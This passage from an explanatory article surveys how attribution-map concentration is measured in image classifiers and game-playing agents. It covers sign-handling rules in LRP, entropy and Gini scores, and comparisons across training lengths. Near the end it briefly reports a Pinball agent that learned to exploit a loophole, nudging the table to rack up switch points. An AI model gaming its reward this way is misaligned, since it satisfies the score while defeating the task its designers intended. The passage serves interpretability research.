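With more than one layer, the weights matter again under the 2 and −1 rule. Each unit of positive relevance produces 2 positive units and 1 negative unit in the layer below. The signs are reversed for negative relevance, so each negative unit produces 1 positive unit and 2 negative units. Starting from one positive unit at the output, there are 2 positive and 1 negative units after one layer, 5 and 4 after two, and 14 and 13 after three. The positive shares are 0.67, 0.56 and 0.52. After n layers the share is (1 + 3⁻ⁿ)/2, which approaches one half.

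These figures hold if positive and negative relevance never meet. When a neuron or pixel receives both, they cancel, which removes equal amounts of each and raises the share. The formula therefore gives a lower limit, and the actual share can lie anywhere from there up to 1. (The calculation ignores bias terms and assumes that every neuron has inputs of both signs.)

A network with two inputs, both equal to 1, shows the effect of cancellation. One hidden neuron computes A = 3x₁ − x₂ = 2, another computes B = 2x₁ − x₂ = 1, and the output is A − B = 1. The rule gives A a relevance of 2 and B a relevance of −1. A then passes 4 to x₁ and −2 to x₂, while B passes −2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The final scores are 2 and −1, with a positive share of 0.67. If B is 2x₂ − x₁ instead, its value is still 1, but it passes 1 to x₁ and −2 to x₂, so the final scores are 5 and −4, with a positive share of 0.56.

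In the first version of this network, the two x₂ terms cancel, so the output is x₁. The basic rule gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The 2 and −1 rule still gives x₂ a score of −1, so a negative score under this rule does not always mean that an input lowered the output. Comparing positive shares across networks of different depth can also mislead, because the lower limit of the share falls with every layer.

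The positive-only rule never creates negative relevance from a positive output, at any depth, so the positive share is 1 for every model and picture when the explained output is positive. If that output is negative, every score becomes negative or zero and the share drops to 0. The share therefore changes only with the sign of the output. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that all the signs may invert in this way, since a classifier's raw outputs are often not positive.

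Many LRP maps are computed with different rules at different layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a common practice of using a version of the basic rule near the output, the αβ rule in the convolutional layers, and, near the input, a rule that spreads relevance evenly. Such a map can contain negative relevance even if the convolutional layers use the positive-only rule, because that rule passes on negative relevance from the layers above. Readers therefore need to know the rule used at each layer to interpret a positive share.

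### Reasons to drop negative values

One argument is that negative scores are unreliable. Shankar and colleagues examined CLIP models, which rate how well a picture matches a text, and scored every pairing of a word with a patch of the picture. They wanted to reproduce a 1999 experiment in which people hearing "the boy will eat" looked at a cake before anyone mentioned it, so they tested whether a restrictive verb such as "eat" raised the attribution on the right object more than a verb such as "move" did. The effect appeared in all four models with rectified scores, in three with shifted scores, in two with the softmax, and in none with the raw scores.

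The result supports rectification as a way to predict where people look. It is weaker evidence that the negative scores misrepresent the models. People cannot look at an object a negative amount, so a measure without negatives has an advantage. The raw scores also lacked a common scale, which may be part of why they failed. There were only 18 pictures, and the researchers preferred rectification because it worked best on those pictures.

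Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) give a different reason in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*. They trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with 88% accuracy on test images, and computed LRP maps with β between 0 and 1. Higher values of β gave sparser maps. They explain that healthy tissue counts as evidence against the disease, so a small damaged area surrounded by healthy tissue can lose its positive relevance. They preferred β = 0, which keeps all positive contributions regardless of what surrounds them.

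To check this choice, they looked at the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus had more relevance there. The correlation was −0.56 at β = 0 and weakened to −0.36 at β = 1. The positive-only maps agreed better with a known sign of the disease, but this does not establish that they described the network better. The network was the same throughout, so the extra sparsity at high β came from the explanation method alone.

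*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) argues for keeping the signs of attributions, but its results also cast doubt on how informative they are. Cedro and Chlebus averaged the fraction of positive attribution that falls inside an expert's mask and the fraction of negative attribution that falls outside it. Across 11 models and three image collections, the average scores for three gradient-based methods all lay between 0.495 and 0.504, close to the 0.5 that they treat as the level of random attribution. However, a map that is not random can also score 0.5. If 80% of the positive attribution and 80% of the negative lie inside the mask, the score is (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5. The results therefore suggest that positive and negative attribution occupy much the same regions, and that the signs are of little use for locating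 the evidence for the category.

### What disappears with the negative values

The main drawback of rectification is that it discards counter-evidence. In the map that explains why a 3 might be a 9, the negative relevance marks the missing stroke that is evidence against a 9. A rectified map would show only the evidence for a 9. Cedro and Chlebus raise a related objection to absolute values and squares, which keep the counter-evidence but count it as support.

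Neither treatment recovers relevance that cancelled before the map was complete. Nam and colleagues ran LRP on a picture of a dog and separated the positive and negative streams, both of which were strong on the dog. When they combined the streams with weights of 2 and −1, much of the relevance on the dog cancelled, leaving small positive and negative spots close together. Rectifying the combined map keeps only the places where the positive stream was larger, so the result may look sparse even though the network responded strongly to the whole dog.

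Their method, relative attributing propagation, addresses this by changing what the sign means. It gives positive relevance to neurons with a large influence in either direction and negative relevance to those with little influence. Its positive relevance therefore includes strong evidence against the output, so its positive share cannot be compared with LRP's.

Using the positive-only rule throughout avoids cancellation but can make maps for different classes look alike. Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied it to a picture of a dog and a cat, once to explain "Bernese mountain dog" and once to explain "tiger cat", and both maps highlighted much the same areas. Without the opposing contributions, the maps mostly showed what activated the network in general, so their concentration scores would reveal little about the evidence for either animal.

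## How the score changes when the model does not

Treating negative scores differently can change a map's concentration even when the model and the input stay the same. So can rescaling the scores, using another attribution method, changing the resolution or adding noise.

### Rescaling

Squaring every score and dividing by the new total does not change their order. In map X, where one region contributes 0.55 and nine contribute 0.05 each, the strongest region's share rises to 0.93 and each of the others falls to 0.008. The entropy drops from 1.68 to 0.40 nats, and the effective number of regions drops from 5.3 to 1.5. A perturbation test that removes regions in order of their scores gives the same result for both versions.

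Squaring hardly affects map Z, because nearly all its attribution lies in five equal regions. Taking square roots instead makes X much more diffuse, enough to reverse the order of the two maps:

| Scores used | Entropy of X | Entropy of Z | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square roots | 2.19 | 1.77 | Z |
| Original | 1.68 | 1.73 | X |
| Squares | 0.40 | 1.66 | X |

Researchers often rescale maps without calling it that. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, so many methods produce three scores per pixel, which researchers have to combine into one. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tried ten ways of doing this, using a network that answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. Each question in their simpler set concerns one object,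 so they knew where the relevance should lie.

The maps received two scores. The first was the share of all relevance that fell on the object. The second was the fraction of top-ranked pixels that lay on the object, counting as many pixels as the object contains. Summing the squares of each pixel's three numbers worked best for the first score, and taking their largest absolute value worked best for the second. Squaring may have helped the first score partly because it concentrates the map. If the strongest pixels mostly lie on the object, squaring moves more of the total there without changing the ranking.

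### Attribution method

Different attribution methods can produce maps of very different concentration for the same model. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, maps from attention weights and from ValueZeroing, a method that blanks out a word's contribution inside the network, had lower entropy than maps from most other methods. The comparison between models also depended on the method. Gradient-based maps had higher entropy for the translation model mBART than for Marian-MT, another translation model.

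A method's settings matter too. Arras and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients for the same network with three baselines. With a black baseline, only 27% of the relevance fell on the right object on average. A baseline with the average colour of the training pictures worked best. The pictures have a grey background, which is much closer to that average than to black. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so the average-colour baseline nearly eliminates the background scores.

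They found that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, was similarly sensitive to its settings. It worked best with 300 copies and a noise level of 5%. When they followed its inventors' advice and used at most 100 copies and a noise level of at least 10%, the share of relevance on the object was at least 0.10 lower.

Some methods cannot produce a highly concentrated map. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* disturbs the image in a sliding window of 5 by 5 pixels and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. Each pixel's score is the average over all the windows that contain it. Suppose only one pixel matters and disturbing it always has the same effect. The 25 windows that contain it all receive the same score, and neighbouring pixels share some of those windows, so the attribution spreads over a square of 9 by 9 pixels,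 with an entropy of 4.16 nats and an effective number of 64 pixels.

### Resolution

The number of positions in a map limits its entropy. Chou computed gradient maps of 224 by 224 pixels, which have a maximum entropy of 10.82 nats. The Grad-CAM and LRP maps of the same models had 14 by 14 patches, for a maximum of 5.28 nats. A uniform Grad-CAM map therefore has lower entropy than a gradient map that spreads its attribution equally over 200 of its 50,176 pixels.

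The entropy of a pixel map can be split into two parts. If the contributions within each patch are added up, then:

pixel entropy = entropy of the patch totals + average entropy within the patches

The entropy of a pixel-level attribution map is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the patch totals, which measures how widely the attribution spreads across the picture. The second is the average entropy within patches, weighted by each patch's share of the attribution, which measures how evenly the attribution spreads inside each patch. For patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the second part can be anything from 0 to 5.55 nats, so two maps with identical patch totals can differ in entropy by up to 5.55 nats because one is smooth and the other grainy.

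Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, show that a difference between models may appear only at some resolutions. They compared the standard CLIP image model with four adversarially robust versions, which were trained further on images altered slightly to mislead them. For each version, they trained a decoder to predict the model's internal description of a picture from a brain scan of someone looking at it. They then covered squares of the picture, from 3 to 65 pixels wide, and recorded how much the match between the prediction and the model's description worsened. The resulting maps therefore explain this match, not a classification by CLIP.

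At full resolution, the average normalised entropy was 0.991 for standard CLIP and between 0.986 and 0.990 for the robust versions, so Bok and colleagues concluded that overall spread did not distinguish the models. They then made the maps coarser by replacing each block of pixels with its maximum. As the blocks grew, the entropy fell for the robust versions but stayed fairly stable for standard CLIP. Replacing each block with its average showed the same difference between the models.

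Averaging a map over patches can lower or raise its normalised entropy, depending on whether the map's unevenness is coarse or fine. For example, a map of 224 by 224 pixels with a normalised entropy of 0.988 is 0.13 nats below the maximum. If the map is smooth within each patch, averaging down to 14 by 14 patches preserves this gap but reduces the maximum to 5.28 nats, so the normalised entropy falls to 0.975. If all the unevenness lies within the patches, averaging removes it and the normalised entropy rises to 1. The results suggest that the robust versions' maps vary over larger areas, while more of the variation in the standard CLIP maps is fine-grained.

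### Noise

Noise can raise or lower a map's entropy. Suppose 100 pixels in a 224 by 224 map share all the attribution equally. If noise gives every other pixel a score 1/500 as large, the background holds half of the total attribution. The effective number of pixels rises from 100 to about 4,500, and the Gini index falls from nearly 1 to 0.50. A few extreme spikes lower the entropy because they take most of the attribution, which makes the map appear highly concentrated.

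Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, examined how well concentration measures reflect noise. Their method, ERIG, is a variant of Integrated Gradients. At each step from the baseline to the input, these methods divide the change in output among the pixels. Integrated Gradients divides it roughly in proportion to the gradients, and an earlier variant called IDGI in proportion to the squared gradients. ERIG divides the squared gradients by a number called the temperature, then applies a softmax to get each pixel's share. A low temperature gives most of the change to a few pixels, while a high one divides it almost equally.

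In an appendix, they applied five concentration measures to maps from six methods on six image classifiers. The measures were normalised attribution entropy, histogram entropy, the Gini index and two measures based on JPEG compression: the size of the compressed file and the error that compression introduces. The results for one classifier, ResNet101, show how much the measures disagree:

| Method | Normalised entropy | Gini index | Insertion score | Overlap with object |
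|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.9976 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| IDGI | 0.8910 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.9978 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.9980 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.9968 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| ERIG | 0.8748 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

(The insertion score is high if the classifier's confidence rises quickly as pixels appear in order of their scores. Overlap is the area that the map and the object's outline share, divided by the area that either covers.)

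ERIG had the lowest entropy on all six classifiers, but IDGI had the highest Gini index on five of them. Guided Integrated Gradients was the most diffuse method by entropy on every classifier, yet it was always among the three most concentrated by the Gini index. Myana and colleagues explain that IDGI's maps contain a few isolated, extremely large values, which raise the Gini index. ERIG's maps lack these spikes and have little background noise, which lowers the entropy and makes the image easier to compress.

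The way the maps were prepared probably also contributes to the disagreement. Myana and colleagues computed the entropy from a greyscale image with 256 levels and the Gini index from a different version of the map made for display. A map of 224 by 224 pixels with a normalised entropy of 0.9976 cannot have a Gini index above about 0.13, yet the table gives 0.70 for Integrated Gradients, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of contributions. If the greyscale conversion turns the most negative score black, a score of zero becomes grey. A mostly grey image has nearly equal contributions everywhere, which would explain why four methods have entropies so close to the maximum.

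IDGI had the second-lowest entropy on every classifier but also the smallest overlap with the object. Myana and colleagues conclude that its attribution lies in a few irregularities of the gradient. They note that a map concentrated on the object and one concentrated on a few noise pixels can have similar scores, because concentration measures do not depend on where the values are in a map.

This is true of entropy and the Gini index by definition, but the overlap figures are weaker evidence that IDGI's spikes are noise. To measure overlap, Myana and colleagues scaled each map from 0 to 1 and kept the pixels above a series of thresholds. If a few pixels are far stronger than the rest, only those pass, and the overlap is tiny even when they all lie on the object. Arras and colleagues also object that overlap scores are higher for maps that cover the whole object, even though a classifier may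 use only part of it. IDGI also had the highest insertion score on ResNet101, so its ranking of the pixels was informative.

Myana and colleagues also propose measuring noise directly by how unpredictably neighbouring scores fluctuate. Their noise measure correlated at no more than 0.66 with any concentration measure, and at no more than 0.43 without ERIG. It correlated at 0.91 to 0.93 with two measures of how much a map changes when the input changes slightly. But all three measures depend on the size of the raw scores, so some of this agreement may reflect size instead of noise. Dividing every score by 100 would improve the noise measure by 4 units without changing how the map looks, and ERIG led the next-best method by 7 to 11 units. The noise measure's correlation with a stability measure unaffected by scale was about 0.5, and about 0.2 without ERIG.

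### Measuring spatial compactness

Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, propose a score that does use positions, called Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness (MST-C). It works as follows:

1. Take the absolute values of the scores and keep the highest fifth of the pixels. This leaves about 10,000 pixels in a map of 224 by 224.
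2. Link each of these pixels to its 500 nearest neighbours among them, and record the length of each link.
3. Find the set of links that connects all the pixels with the smallest total length. This is the minimum spanning tree.
4. Divide the number of pixels by the length of the tree. The result is close to 1 if the pixels touch and lower if there are gaps between them.
5. Draw the smallest convex outline around all the pixels and divide 1 by the square root of its area.
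6. Multiply the results of steps 4 and 5, and scale the product by a constant.

A high MST-C means that the strongest pixels lie close together in a small area. Squaring the scores in a map does not change its MST-C, because pixels are kept by rank alone, but shuffling the scores across the picture generally does. Entropy changes when the scores are squared but not when they are shuffled.

On 250 photographs and a ResNet34 classifier, Grad-CAM had an average MST-C of 265 and Integrated Gradients had 116. The tree was about 10,050 pixels long for Grad-CAM, which is almost the minimum for 10,000 pixels, so nearly all the pixels touched. For Integrated Gradients it was about 12,460. The outline contributed more to the gap than the tree did. The square root of its area was about 124 for Grad-CAM and 220 for Integrated Gradients, in an image 224 pixels wide, so the strongest pixels of the Integrated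 Gradients maps reached almost every edge.

Much of Grad-CAM's high score comes from its coarseness. ResNet34's last convolutional layer has a grid of only 7 by 7, and stretching 49 values over a whole image produces smooth patches. On VGG-16, whose grid is 14 by 14, Grad-CAM's score was lower, at 198, while Integrated Gradients' score hardly changed, at 118. Mesgari and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's higher score on ResNet34 to the network's design, but they do not separate the effect of the design from that of the grid size.

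They tested the effect of coarseness within one network by changing LRP to spread relevance evenly through the lowest layers of VGG-16, which blurs the map. The score peaked at 308 with ten such layers, although they judged the maps visually best with about one. They acknowledge that MST-C is biased towards blobs.

The score was also largely independent of whether a map was right, with no consistent relationship to localisation or to a perturbation test of faithfulness. It did correlate with the Gini index, at up to 0.85. Mesgari and colleagues regard the score as a measure of how legible a map is, but they have not tested this with users.

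Two maps presented to show that MST-C adds information have effective complexities of 50,172 and 50,176 but MST-C scores of 161 and 125. Both effective complexities are at or near the maximum of 50,176 for images of this size, so the example shows that effective complexity had stopped distinguishing between maps. It is weaker evidence that the two maps were equally complex.

### An artefact of the network's design

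One version of LRP had an MST-C of 131 on ResNet34 and 119 on VGG-16. Mesgari and colleagues trace the difference to ResNet's shortcut connections, which carry signals past some layers. When a ResNet reduces the resolution of its grids, some shortcuts use only every second position in each direction. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) explains that only a quarter of the positions in such a layer receive any gradient, and that these positions form a fixed grid.

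This pattern affects concentration scores regardless of what the network has learned. If those positions all receive the same gradient, the map has a Gini index of 0.75 and an entropy 1.39 nats below the maximum. The effect is smaller in a complete ResNet because other layers run alongside the shortcut and pass gradients to the positions it skips.

Larger filters can also leave a regular pattern. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2-by-2 filter that moves across a uniform image two pixels at a time. Three of its weights are 1 and the fourth is −1, so three quarters of the pixels receive a gradient of 1 and the rest receive −1. Taking absolute values makes this map even, with a Gini index of 0, while setting negative scores to zero gives an index of 0.25.

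### Methods that make maps sparse by design

Some attribution methods have a setting that controls how sparse the map is. *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues, 2024) modifies LRP to discard weak relevance as it propagates back through the network. At each layer except the input, the method ranks the neurons by relevance and removes the weakest, up to a chosen proportion p of the total. It redistributes the lost relevance to the remaining neurons, so the total relevance stays the same. It treats positive and negative relevance separately.

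For example, suppose four neurons have relevances of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and p is 0.25. The method can remove at most 3.75 of the total relevance of 15, so it removes the two weakest neurons, whose relevances add up to 3. In the simpler version, it then multiplies the other two by 15/12, giving 10 and 5. The entropy in this layer falls from 1.14 to 0.64 nats. The network does not change, since the pruning applies only to the explanation.

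The second version sets the activations of the removed neurons to zero in the LRP formula and redistributes the relevance. This can flip the sign of a neuron's relevance because it changes the share each neuron receives. The simpler version preserves the signs at the layer where it prunes.

Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues tested both versions on two image classifiers, with p from 0 to 0.95. The Gini index rose steeply even for p below 0.2. The share of relevance on the object also rose at first, which suggests that much of the discarded relevance belonged to the background. At higher p, this share fell as the method began to remove relevance from the object. The maps did slightly worse than ordinary LRP in a perturbation test, except for the second version with p below 0.3. This gap came mainly from the less important features, since removing the most important ones lowered the classifier's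 score about as steeply as with ordinary LRP.

The higher Gini index of these maps cannot be evidence about the classifiers, because p produced it. The improvement in localisation is more informative, because discarding weak relevance does not guarantee that a larger share of what remains will lie on the object.

### Fair comparisons

A fair comparison of concentration between models requires the same images, attribution method, settings, resolution, treatment of signs and rescaling. Chou's comparison largely meets these conditions because the models share a design. It also uses three attribution methods, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one explains the result.

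Using the same images matters because scores vary so much from one image to another. In the study by Bok and colleagues, the normalised entropy of one robust model's maps ranged from 0.934 to 0.999 across a single person's brain scans, while its average differed from standard CLIP's by only 0.003. Comparing the models image by image removes much of this variation.

The same attribution method may treat models with different designs differently. Grad-CAM's grid size varies between models, and some networks add regular patterns to their gradients. Summing contributions over the same coarse patches for every model puts pixel maps on a common scale and removes patterns finer than the patches, but it cannot restore detail that is missing from a 7-by-7 grid.

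When two attribution methods produce maps of different concentration for the same model, the difference comes from the methods. It can help someone choose a method that gives short explanations, but it does not show which method is more faithful.

Even a fair comparison may depend on how the scores are scaled, as the reversal between maps X and Z shows. Researchers can check by repeating the comparison with the square roots and squares of the scores. If the models stay in the same order, their ranking does not depend on which of these scalings is used, although the size of the difference does.

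## Whether maps become more concentrated as models train

The 2015 paper by Samek and colleagues contains an early version of the idea that better networks have more concentrated maps. They wanted heatmaps to be sparse, and they wrote that in their experience heatmaps became more intuitive as classifiers became more accurate. Two of their experiments are relevant to the idea, but neither measured how concentration changes during training.

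The first experiment compared three attribution methods on fixed networks by saving each heatmap as an image file and averaging the file sizes over three collections of photographs. The methods were the gradient method, LRP, and deconvolution, which works backwards through the network much like the gradient method but discards negative signals.

| Method | PNG file (KB) | JPEG file (KB) |
|---|---|---|
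| Gradient | 177–183 | 22–25 |
| Deconvolution | 164–167 | 18–20 |
| LRP | 154–155 | 13–14 |

LRP heatmaps also had the lowest entropy according to MATLAB's histogram entropy function. The three methods ranked in the same order in the perturbation test, with LRP first and the gradient method last. Simpler heatmaps were therefore more faithful in this experiment, but three methods are too few to establish a general rule, and neither file size nor histogram entropy measures concentration. Every method was applied to the same networks, so the differences are not evidence about the effects of training.

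In the second experiment, Samek and colleagues tested a network at different stages of training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. At each stage they measured its accuracy and the area over the perturbation curve, which is large when overwriting the top-ranked squares makes the network's score fall quickly. The two rose together. They argued that a poorly trained network relies on statistics of the whole image, while a well-trained one picks out the relevant structures. They suggested using the area to judge networks of the same design without labelled test images, but left a thorough study to later work.

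The area depends on the order of a map's scores, not their sizes, so it does not measure concentration. It can also grow when the map stays the same. Doubling all of a network's output scores doubles every fall in those scores, so part of the rise in area could come from the output scores getting larger during training.

### Entropy in 522 vision transformers

Chou measured entropy for 522 classifiers, all small vision transformers. These networks cut a picture into patches (here 16 by 16 pixels) and repeatedly exchange information between them. Each classifier learned to sort the photographs of ImageNet-1k into 1,000 categories.

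The study was mainly about cropping. Image classifiers usually train on random crops of photographs, and a standard recipe called Inception crop sets the crop sizes. Chou noticed that the machine learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch implement this recipe differently, with TensorFlow choosing small crops more often. Because crop size determines how much of a picture the model processes at once, Chou expected it to affect how sparse the maps were.

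The main experiment used 30 distributions of crop sizes and five training lengths: 30, 60, 90, 150 and 300 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. For each combination, Chou trained three models with different random seeds, 450 in total, using AdamW, a common optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights).

For each model and attribution method, Chou averaged the entropy over the 50,000 images. All the maps explained the correct category, and the Grad-CAM and LRP maps came from the last layer.

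The entropy of the gradient, Grad-CAM and LRP maps fell as training length increased, though less for LRP. The entropies of individual images also shifted downwards, so the result was not due to a few unusual images. Gradient entropy did not correlate with the distribution of crop sizes.

The agreement between methods helps rule out a drop in fine-grained noise inside each patch, which could have explained a change in the pixel-level gradient maps alone. The Grad-CAM and LRP maps have no detail below the level of a patch, so their attribution must have become less evenly spread across the patches. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies on fewer parts of the picture, because by the last layer of a transformer, each patch position already combines information from other positions.

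Chou repeated part of the experiment with another optimiser, Scion, adding 72 models. These included runs with four strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Entropy again generally fell with longer training, and gradient entropy did not correlate with weight decay.

Learning-rate warm-up is a possible flaw in the main experiment. The AdamW runs began with 10,000 steps (about eight epochs) in which the learning rate rose gradually. These steps made up more than a quarter of the shortest runs but less than 3% of the longest. The Scion runs had no warm-up, so warm-up cannot fully explain the trend.

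The study covers one network design and one dataset, and it does not explain the trend. Each model was also trained in a separate run, with a learning rate that declined on a schedule fitted to the run's planned length, so a 30-epoch model differs from a 300-epoch model stopped after 30 epochs. The results show that finished models have more concentrated maps if they trained for longer, but not how concentration changes during a single run.

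### Training length or accuracy

Longer training usually made the models more accurate and their maps more concentrated. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the 30 crop distributions at each training length in Chou's AdamW experiments. Each figure is an average over three models.

| Epochs | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.59% | 70.66% |
| 60 | 72.77% | 75.66% |
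| 90 | 75.76% | 77.39% |
| 150 | 77.27% | 78.75% |
| 300 | 77.44% | 79.80% |

The accuracy ranges for models trained for 30, 60 and 90 epochs do not overlap. Anything that changes steadily with training length will therefore correlate with accuracy across these models, even if it is otherwise unrelated to accuracy. Someone who compared map entropy and accuracy without knowing how long each model had trained could easily conclude that concentrated maps indicate a better model.

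One way to separate the effects of accuracy and training length is to compare equally accurate models trained for different lengths of time. With one of the crop distributions, which always used at least half of the picture, accuracy was 77.57% after 150 epochs and 77.63% after 300. This difference is smaller than the variation between the three 150-epoch models. With revised labels that allow several correct categories per picture, accuracy was 83.41% at both lengths.

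Chou writes that entropy always decreased with longer training in the AdamW experiments. If that holds for this crop distribution, the second 150 epochs made the maps more concentrated without making the models more accurate. This is an inference, because Chou plots the entropies but gives no numerical value for this setting.

The Scion models provide a similar pair. Accuracy was 78.68% after 90 epochs with the best weight decay and 78.64% after 300 epochs with twice that weight decay. Entropy generally fell with training length and did not correlate with weight decay, which again suggests, but does not directly show, that the 300-epoch models probably had more concentrated maps.

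The other approach is to hold training length fixed and check whether entropy falls as accuracy rises. With the TensorFlow crop at 30 epochs, raising the minimum crop size from 2.5% to 25% of the picture increased accuracy from 64.59% to 69.15%. Entropy did not correlate with crop size, so this gain apparently came without a matching fall in entropy.

However, the best crop size depends on training length, which weakens the evidence from crop sizes. With the TensorFlow crop, a minimum of 25% gave the highest accuracy at 30 epochs but the lowest at 300. If more accurate models had lower entropy at every training length, large crops would go with low entropy in short runs and high entropy in long ones, and the two patterns could cancel out when all the models are pooled. Correlating entropy with accuracy separately at each training length would show whether more accurate models do have lower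 entropy. Chou's plots contain the data for this, but the paper does not give the correlations.

Explaining the correct category even when the model predicted another could also contribute to the trend. The 30-epoch models were wrong on 29% to 35% of the images, and the 300-epoch models on 20% to 23%. If maps of the correct category are more diffuse for misclassified images, they would raise the average entropy of the 30-epoch models more. Comparing only the images that every model classified correctly would remove this effect.

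On balance, entropy in these models seems to track training length more closely than it tracks accuracy. Studies that use entropy to compare how well models have learned should therefore match the models for training length, or at least report it.

Network depth may also affect entropy. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* plots entropy against accuracy for networks with different numbers of layers. At equal accuracy, shallower networks tended to have higher entropy. The effect was small, and the paper leaves a more controlled comparison to future work.

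### Training objectives that change the maps

What a model is trained to do can also affect how sparse its maps are. Chalasani and colleagues studied adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to the input designed to mislead it. They used three image collections, one each of handwritten digits, clothing and colour photographs. On all three, Integrated Gradients maps were much sparser for adversarially trained networks than for networks trained in other ways. On the digits and clothing, the difference was even larger with DeepSHAP, another attribution method. The researchers could not get DeepSHAP to run properly on the photographs.

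*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on two-layer networks. These are trained with a penalty on the size of their gradients, which stands in for adversarial training, and a penalty on their weights. The paper proves that, among networks with the best possible accuracy, this training favours those that minimise a combination of a measure of the network's complexity and the average sum of the absolute values of its gradient.

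The second quantity makes the maps sparse. The gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) have the same Euclidean length, but their absolute values sum to 1 and 2 respectively. Penalising the sum therefore favours the first gradient, which is nonzero for only one feature. In this setting, all the candidate networks are equally accurate, so a sparser map cannot indicate a more accurate network.

The proof holds only if the weight penalty is as strong as the adversarial one, and it does not cover the original form of adversarial training. It also does not explain Chou's results, because those models differed in training length, not in whether they had adversarial training.

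*Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors* (2023) tracked the entropy of class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, while networks were trained to tell real faces from computer-generated ones. Some networks learned from the correct answers alone, while others were also penalised when their maps differed from the regions that people had marked as important. The maps had lower entropy with human guidance, and lower entropy was associated with better performance.

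This is evidence that entropy and performance can be linked during training, but the additional objective acts directly on the maps. If people mark small regions, the objective lowers entropy whether or not the network gets better at detecting fakes. The marked regions may also have helped the network find useful evidence, which would improve performance however concentrated they were. A control that pulled the maps towards equally small regions in the wrong places would help separate the two effects.

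### Agents learning to play video games

Video games are convenient for studying how maps change during training. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Researchers can save the agent's network at intervals and compute maps for the same game frames each time. They often call the results the agent's "attention", though most of these studies use attribution maps rather than attention weights. The studies also tend to measure which objects receive attribution, not how concentrated it is.

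Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the agent's outputs changed. They trained agents for 40 million frames and compared maps from every ten million by eye. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, the early maps were unfocused. Later, the part of the network that chooses actions was most sensitive to the ball and paddle, and the part that estimates future reward became sensitive to the corner where skilled players dig a tunnel through the wall. The maps in Space Invaders also started out unfocused, but in Pong they changed only slightly.

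Lapuschkin and colleagues measured a similar development in Breakout. They divided the average relevance of an object's pixels by the average relevance of all pixels in the frame. Over six training runs, relevance appeared first on the ball and paddle and rose later on the tunnel area, as the agent learned to dig.

Their Pinball agent shows that maps can also narrow as an agent learns to exploit a loophole. After extensive training, its maps focused on a few pixels around high-scoring switches and largely ignored the flippers. The agent had learned to nudge the table so that the ball repeatedly passed over a switch, which earned very high scores but would soon have ended the game on a real pinball machine.

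In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used expert players' eye movements as an outside standard for agents' maps in six Atari games. They trained a separate network to predict where an expert would look, then correlated its predictions with the maps. The correlation was 0.17 for untrained agents and 0.32 for fully trained ones. Within each game, this correlation was itself correlated with the agent's score, at 0.81 on average.

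Training length is again a problem because scores and similarity to human gaze both tend to rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Guo and colleagues included useful controls, replacing the gaze predictions with a map of movement on the screen or a map of eye-catching colours and edges. The correlation with score was only 0.40 for the movement map and −0.26 for the map of colours and edges. Similarity to human gaze followed the score more closely than similarity to either of these maps did.

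In another experiment, they varied only the discount factor, which controls how much an agent values later rewards. In Breakout, attribution was mainly on the ball at a factor of 0.9, on both the ball and the display of remaining lives at 0.99, and mainly on the display at 0.9999. Similarity to human gaze and the average score across games both peaked at 0.9, but in most games the best score came at 0.99. An agent can therefore do better with its attribution spread over more objects, if the additional ones matter later in the game.

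Explanations of such maps need testing. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) collected published claims about game-playing agents, such as the claim that an agent sees tunnelling as a good strategy, based on its attention resting on the end of the tunnel. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) report that researchers had tested only 7% of the claims experimentally. Their own study, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined maps with tests of the agents' behaviour.

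In one study, researchers trained agents with four learning algorithms and tracked the share of relevance on each object, using the same 50 frames throughout training. In Breakout, relevance moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle early in training, before the agents' scores improved noticeably.

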